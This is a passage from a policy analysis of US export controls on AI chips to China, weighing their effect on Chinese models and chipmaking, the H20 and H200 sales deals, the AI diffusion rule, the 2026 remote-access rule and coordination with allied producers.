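The effect on Chinese models is less clear. CFR reports that the computing power needed to train a leading model has multiplied by about 4.2 each year since 2018. At that rate, a country with one-sixth of America's computing power could train a comparable model about 15 months later, if both countries devoted the same share to training. The best Chinese models have trailed by less than that. Chinese developers may be making up for some of the shortage by using more efficient methods or concentrating their chips on a few important projects.

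Computing power is also only one of several things AI developers need. Feith (2026), a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute who told the Senate that export controls were important to America's advantage, listed talent, capital, energy and data as well. The controls may therefore be only part of the reason if Chinese models lag, but they may have prevented the models from drawing level even if the gap is small.

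The Chinese company DeepSeek drew worldwide attention with its models in early 2025. Allen concluded in CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* that its success reflected genuine technical breakthroughs but also, in part, failures in how Washington had carried out the earlier controls. If so, DeepSeek's success is a reason to enforce the controls better. A sceptic could reply that such failures are inevitable, and that Washington should judge controls by how they work in practice.

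DeepSeek's later V4 model can run on Huawei and Cambricon chips. The newsletter article *Where Are They Now* describes it as the first leading Chinese model that its developers adapted to Chinese chips from the start. This applies to inference, which means using a finished model to answer users' requests. Training usually demands more of the hardware, and the evidence about which chips trained V4 is disputed. Several sources point to a mix of Nvidia H800 and Huawei Ascend chips, so V4 doesn't show that Chinese chips can replace Nvidia's for training a leading model.

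Comparisons between the best models also miss some of the harm from a chip shortage. A company can train an excellent model and still lack the chips to offer it to many customers. Wang seems to have had this in mind when warning about adoption. The controls could therefore slow the spread of AI through China's economy and armed forces even if Chinese laboratories stayed close to the frontier.

### Will China's chip industry catch up sooner?

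Luck's argument about substitution addresses this part of the debate. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* makes a strong version of this argument, claiming that depriving China of American AI chips will make it better at developing its own and so weaken American leadership.

The figures from Shivakumar, Wessner and Howell are consistent with this. Before the controls, Chinese companies supplied about 10–15 percent of the chipmaking equipment that China bought. Their share rose from 25 percent in 2024 to 35 percent in 2025, above the government's target of 30 percent. The research firm TrendForce projected that Chinese companies would supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

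However, market share is an imperfect measure of progress, because if Washington bans most foreign AI chips, the Chinese share of the remaining market rises even if Chinese chips don't improve. The equipment figures are more informative, because Chinese factories could still buy many foreign machines. But much of the growth was probably in machines for older types of chips, as the CSIS article acknowledges.

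China might also have made much of this progress without the controls. It began its largest push for a domestic chip industry in 2014, eight years before the United States restricted AI chips, and has since put an estimated $150 billion of public money into it. FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that supports the controls, cites this history to argue that the controls did not cause China's chip drive. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) likewise notes that China planned a domestic AI supply chain long before the United States limited chip sales.

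According to Export Compliance Daily's *Export Controls Have Helped Nvidia Stay Ahead of Chinese, Researcher Says* (2025), Allen adds that in 2020 Beijing gave its industry three years to stop using foreign technology. Washington had not yet restricted Nvidia's chips, but it had put Huawei on the Entity List the year before, so the order could have been a response to American controls. The money China has spent since 2014 is better evidence of an independent policy. The government wanted that spending to help Chinese chips meet 70 percent of domestic demand by 2025, but they met only about 30 percent. The controls may well have helped the policy by giving Chinese chipmakers the willing customers they had lacked.

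Selling China more chips now seems unlikely to reverse the process. Washington allowed H20 sales in August 2025, but in September Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy from Nvidia. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) takes this as proof that the earlier American ban had served China's goals. It is at least as good evidence that Beijing will protect its chipmakers whether or not Washington restricts sales.

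The H200 had a similar reception. The US required the chips to stay in China, but Beijing told companies to buy Nvidia chips only for their operations abroad, so buyers could hardly satisfy both governments. By April 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to the newsletter AI Central. That November, Emily Harding of CSIS said some policymakers felt misled by the argument that chip sales would hold back China's own industry, according to EconoTimes' *Emily Harding says US chip exports to China need closer scrutiny*.

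A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Chinese chipmakers more customers, but a ban on advanced chipmaking machines makes it harder for them to produce what those customers want. The equipment controls have so far largely kept Chinese factories from advancing beyond the 7-nanometer generation of chips, which is several generations old. China is working on ways past this limit. SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometer capacity in 2026 and was running pilot production at 5 nanometers with older machines, according to AI Central. Scientists in Shenzhen have also reportedly built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells. The prototype is far from ready for continuous factory use, but it suggests that China may eventually get past the limit.

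Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, argues that the controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership, and recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation.

Rhodium Group's projections help to show what such a delay might be worth. Goujon and Reynolds compare two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese firms rent American computing power through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington shuts down smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraws the H200 licenses. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use:

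| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

If Chinese chipmaking would grow at the same pace under either policy, the stricter one leaves the United States further ahead in every column. But Luck's argument implies that stricter controls make rapid growth more likely. If chipmaking would grow rapidly under the stricter policy and slowly under the looser one, the American advantage in 2030 would be fivefold under both, and the stricter policy would have given the United States only a bigger lead before then. That assumption is extreme, given how determined Beijing already is, so the actual effect is probably somewhere between these two cases.

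Even a temporary lead could be valuable. Goujon and Reynolds trace much of the dispute to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls believe that the United States has only a short time to use its advantage before AI can build its successors without human help. If they are right, Chinese chips that become competitive in 2030 may arrive too late to matter. Huang and others expect more gradual progress, which would make it much more important who supplies the Chinese market in the 2030s.

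## Should Washington bargain with chip controls, impose them worldwide or agree them with allies?

Luck wants Washington to stop bargaining with export controls and instead agree them with small groups of allies. He bases his argument against bargaining mainly on the events of 2025, when the United States and China twice used export controls against each other and twice called a truce.

### How controls became bargaining chips

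Washington used to keep its controls out of trade talks, according to Luck, Koren, Kennedy and Mazzocco in the CSIS commentary on the export control arms race. It adjusted them when an adversary changed its behavior, when new technology reduced a risk or when a new threat appeared.

That changed in 2025, when President Trump announced very high tariffs on 2 April and China responded by adding several rare earths, metals that many electronic goods and weapons need, to its control list. Exports slowed immediately. In mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend AI chips, China stopped exporting rare earths to any country.

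Washington then imposed new controls of its own. Besides the short-lived ban on chip-design software, it restricted exports of ethane, which is used to make plastics and has no clear importance for national security. It also suspended licenses it had granted for machine tools and aviation equipment. In June the two governments made a deal. China would license rare earth exports, and the United States would lift its new controls, license sales of Nvidia's H20 and, at least implicitly, hold off on further controls.

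The deal held for three months. In late September BIS issued the "affiliates rule", which extended its controls to subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. Two weeks later China announced much wider rare earth controls. Like the American foreign direct product rule, they also applied abroad, to goods that other countries make with Chinese rare earths. After talks in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, each side suspended its new rules for a year.

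When the year ran out, both governments briefly extended their suspensions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) postpones the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. China's pause on its October 2025 controls now ends on the same day, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). China has also extended, until 27 January, its suspension of an older ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, according to People's Daily Online's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026).

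The matching dates make it hard to see the affiliates rule as purely a security measure, because any danger in selling to subsidiaries of listed companies would be the same whether or not China was selling rare earths.

### What a traded control costs

Luck and colleagues argue that such trades make allies doubt Washington's motives. American officials ask the Dutch and Japanese governments to give up sales on the grounds that the goods are too dangerous for China to have. If Washington then licenses sensitive goods in return for rare earths, those governments may conclude that it wanted a commercial advantage all along. They may also fear that Washington will reverse course after their own companies have given up Chinese customers. If retaliation gets a control lifted, Beijing also has more reason to retaliate again.

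However, giving up a minor chip control might make the country safer if it ended a cutoff of rare earths, which American weapons makers need. Schelling's criterion would allow the exchange, because it includes every harm from a control, including retaliation. The bargaining also worked in a narrow sense, since China agreed to license rare earths again. But China had imposed those limits in response to American tariffs, so the bargaining partly restored access that Washington had lost through its own trade policy.

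Luck and colleagues document the bargaining better than the damage to Washington's credibility. They don't name an ally that has refused to adopt a control because of the 2025 deals. They are more specific about another harm, which is that Washington effectively paused all export control actions that might affect China after Busan. By putting off security measures to protect the truce, Washington lost some of the use of its controls, regardless of how its allies see the deals.

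### Selling the H20 and the H200

The administration required licenses for the H20 in April 2025. In July it announced that it would approve sales, but it delayed the licenses. On 6 August, Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang agreed that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. AMD accepted the same terms for its MI308 chip. Ray Wang, a semiconductor researcher at the Futurum Group, told Fortune (2025) that the payment was an add-on to the trade truce, meant to raise revenue.

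The deal's legal basis was doubtful. Peter Harrell of the Carnegie Endowment told NPR (2025) that the export control statute bars the government from collecting or requiring fees, though he did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue over a deal they had just accepted. The Tax Policy Center called the payment in effect an export tax, which appears to be unconstitutional.

Other critics worried about what the deal would lead to. Chatham House's *Trump’s AI chip deal with Nvidia and AMD sets a dangerous precedent* (2025) plays down the danger of the chips themselves, which were not the most advanced, and warns that the administration could now use licenses as leverage over private companies. Reinsch, in *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?*, warns more bluntly that if big companies can buy the regulation they want, "the door is open to both corruption and bad policy".

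Luck does not appear to have commented publicly on the revenue share. It fits the pattern he and his colleagues criticize, and is arguably a worse example of it, because an ally can at least see a security reason for wanting rare earths.

The H200 arrangement followed in January 2026, with a more careful legal design. BIS agreed to consider export applications case by case, and the next day Trump put a 25 percent import tariff on the H200 and a comparable AMD chip. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia has to bring the chips into the United States, where the tariff applies, before sending them to China. CNAS (2026) describes the result as effectively a 25 percent export fee, but in form it is a tax on imports, which the Constitution permits.

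Besides revenue and rare earths, the case for selling included keeping Chinese developers as Nvidia's customers. Huang, who lobbied the administration for months, has long argued that the controls encourage Chinese alternatives and shut American companies out of the market, Fortune (2025) reported. Gregory Allen of CSIS objected that the chips would help China now. He said it was "very, very crystal clear" that the best Chinese AI companies thought H20s would help them, Export Compliance Daily reported. His objection is stronger for the H200, which CNAS considers significantly better than anything China can get at home.

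Luck shares Huang's concern about Chinese substitution but opposes trading controls for concessions, so Luck's position on these sales is not obvious. Licensing the H20 because the ban did more harm than good would be consistent with Luck's view, but licensing it in exchange for rare earths would not.

Beijing's limits on imports have since made the question less pressing. It approved the first H200 imports only in August 2026, one case at a time. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licenses were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of these had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*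 (2026). About 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. Chinese customers have probably not paid for most of them, since $2.4 billion for 600,000 chips would be only $4,000 each, far below the normal price.

If Beijing leaves the H200s in a warehouse, it is unlikely to let its companies become dependent on Nvidia, which weakens the case for selling the chips. But few have reached the mainland, so the sales have probably helped Chinese AI less than critics feared.

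BIS's handling of the applications supports Luck more clearly. While other exporters waited many months for an answer, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. If they are right, political priority affected how long applicants waited.

### Limits for the whole world

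In its last week, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which covered nearly every country, not only China. It divided the world into three tiers. The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the United Kingdom (The National, 2025), and its members could buy AI chips with few restrictions. China and other countries under American arms embargoes formed the bottom tier and remained largely unable to buy them.

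About 150 countries were in the middle, including India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. For 2025 through 2027, the rule capped most of them at 790 million on the processing-power scale that BIS uses. An H200 scores just under 16,000, so the cap allowed about 50,000 chips of that class per country. Companies that met security conditions could get more. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced AI models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who wants to run a copy of the model needs them.

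The caps were meant to keep chips from reaching China through third countries, but the rule had other purposes too. Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance controlling the technology, promoting American products and gaining leverage for deals with individual countries. CNAS's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* (2025) endorses the rule's security aims and argues that, despite its risks, it could help preserve American leadership at a critical time.

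Critics expected middle-tier countries to seek alternatives to relying on the United States. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) predicts lower demand for American chips and more investment in computing systems that don't use them. Barath Harithas, writing in CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, saw simple restrictions on China turning into rules on where other countries could put chips and how they had to secure them. Harithas thought it naive to assume that rich countries with AI ambitions would accept staying a generation behind. The CSIS paper expects them to try to join the top tier, but also raises the possibility that they would form their own bloc, aligned with neither Washington nor Beijing.

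Nobody found out who was right. Companies and partner governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule.

Luck does not appear to have published an analysis of the diffusion rule. Judging by the tests in Luck's other work, Luck would probably have supported the rule's aim of stopping diversion to China, which is a security purpose, but opposed its design. Washington imposed the caps alone, on many countries that posed no threat, and partly to gain leverage. The caps also gave those countries a reason to design out American chips. Luck and Gray want Washington to consider how Chinese retaliation might hurt both the United States and its partners, which would have been very hard to estimate for a rule covering most of the world.

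### The November 2026 rule

BIS formally rescinded the diffusion rule in November 2026, in the same document that restricts the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad. Renting chips abroad had become a serious gap in the export controls. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly through remote access to Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

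Under the new rule, a data center anywhere in the world needs a license for advanced chips if it will provide Chinese companies with computing power of more than 12 million on the BIS scale, or roughly 750 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds up the chips in linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among them. The rule also applies when a data center takes on Chinese customers after buying its chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a license.

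The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, so a Chinese company can still rent chips to suggest videos or products to its users. The rule also requires a license to send chips to Malaysia and four other countries, but exempts companies with American headquarters that report their shipments. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data center in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can, which may annoy the host governments much as the diffusion rule did.

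The main difference between the two rules is that the diffusion rule capped how much computing power a country could buy, whoever used it. Under the 2026 rule, an Indian company can build a data center of any size but needs a license to serve Chinese companies on a large scale. That is closer to the narrow controls Luck favors, although Washington again acted alone.

The narrower rule is also harder to enforce. A data center has to know who its customers are and who ultimately owns them, which the Megaspeed case suggests can be hard to establish. Enforcing a cap takes less information, because a country that can import only 50,000 chips cannot pass 100,000 on to China. BIS is trying to make up for this by threatening countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

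The new rule also weakens the claim by Luck and colleagues that bargaining had left Washington unable to use controls for security. It took effect during the truce, and five days later Beijing extended its suspension of the gallium ban. But the extension lasts only two months, and Beijing could still retaliate in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which suggests that senior officials thought the risk to the talks was worth taking.

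### Agreeing controls with allies

If two countries make a machine and only one stops selling it, the buyer can go to the other. This happened with chipmaking equipment, where other countries' exports to China rose sharply while American sales stayed roughly flat. Wolf, a former Commerce Department official who has testified to Congress on export controls, accepts that the United States sometimes has to act alone, but argues that unilateral controls eventually become ineffective and counterproductive unless the other producing countries join.

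Only a few countries hold key chokepoints in AI chips. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from Allen's AI center, lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. A full set of controls on the most advanced equipment therefore requires the agreement of a few governments, not 40.

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which maintains shared lists of dual-use goods, requires every member's consent, so Russia, which is a member, can block any proposal. Luck and colleagues report that a new or revised control takes three years on average, and chips change much faster than that. If Wassenaar had started work on BIS's first chip limits in October 2022, it would typically have finished in late 2025, long after Nvidia had designed the A800 and then the H20 to get around American limits.

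Luck and colleagues add that the number of changes to Wassenaar's lists fell steeply after Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In the act, Congress told BIS to move quickly on emerging technologies, alone if necessary. Wassenaar may have stalled partly because its most powerful member, the United States, had found a quicker way to impose controls, though the timing doesn't prove this.

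In 2024 the United States and several partners began working around the problem through what the commentary calls "Wassenaar Minus One", meaning the members without Russia. Each government writes matching controls into its own law, so no joint vote is necessary. BIS waives its license requirement for many exports to countries that have done so. It introduced its 2024 controls on quantum computers this way.

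Luck and colleagues want to go further, with different groups of countries for different goods. For high-bandwidth memory, the United States and South Korea might be enough, because the three main producers are in those countries. Lithography would need the Netherlands and Japan. A small group could also loosen a control quickly once it no longer served a purpose. They see a use for such coalitions beyond China, particularly to keep Iran from buying foreign parts to rebuild its weapons production.

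Some advocates of tough controls want much the same thing. Just Security, a law and policy journal, has published a call for Washington to rally the countries that make chipmaking equipment to restrict China's access to it, using the Cold War controls on the Soviet bloc as a model.

However, allies take a risk when they join. After China imposed restrictions on Japan in January 2026, rare earth shipments fell by 78 percent in two months, compared with 43 percent for the controlled products as a whole. Two months is too short to distinguish a lasting cut from delays while exporters apply for licenses, and the commentary doesn't attribute the measure to Japan's chip policy. Still, any government that Washington asks to restrict sales to China will have noticed the drop. It also matters to the United States, because Japanese companies process Chinese rare earths for American defense, car and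 chip manufacturers. A coalition would probably not last if it agreed only on what to deny China and had no plan to help a member that China punished.

The most serious doubt about Luck's proposal is whether allies would join without being forced. Each ally profits if it keeps selling while the others stop. Luck and colleagues themselves cite the Dutch government's restrictions on ASML's machines, which came after Washington had claimed authority over them. CSIS (2025) research on allied law found that most allies lack an equivalent of the Entity List or the foreign direct product rule but can generally impose some controls on advanced chips and equipment. Where they haven't, they may be unwilling to impose controls or unable to enforce them.

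American pressure on allies over trade with the Soviet bloc repeatedly caused crises, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War controls. But the Dutch case suggests that pressure and agreement can work together, since the Dutch authorities now enforce controls of their own. Such pressure is most useful when the ally believes Washington will keep its side of the bargain. A Dutch minister who expects the next American trade deal to reopen the Chinese market has good reason to stall.

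Luck and colleagues also want Washington and Beijing to negotiate over export controls in general, including how each country adds goods and companies to its lists, how it checks who uses the goods and how far its rules reach abroad. This is compatible with their opposition to bargaining with controls, because agreeing on how to list a company is different from delisting one in exchange for rare earths. They expect the talks to be "arduous and frustrating". Both governments gained leverage in 2025 by ignoring the kind of limits the talks would set, so neither has an obvious reason to accept them first.
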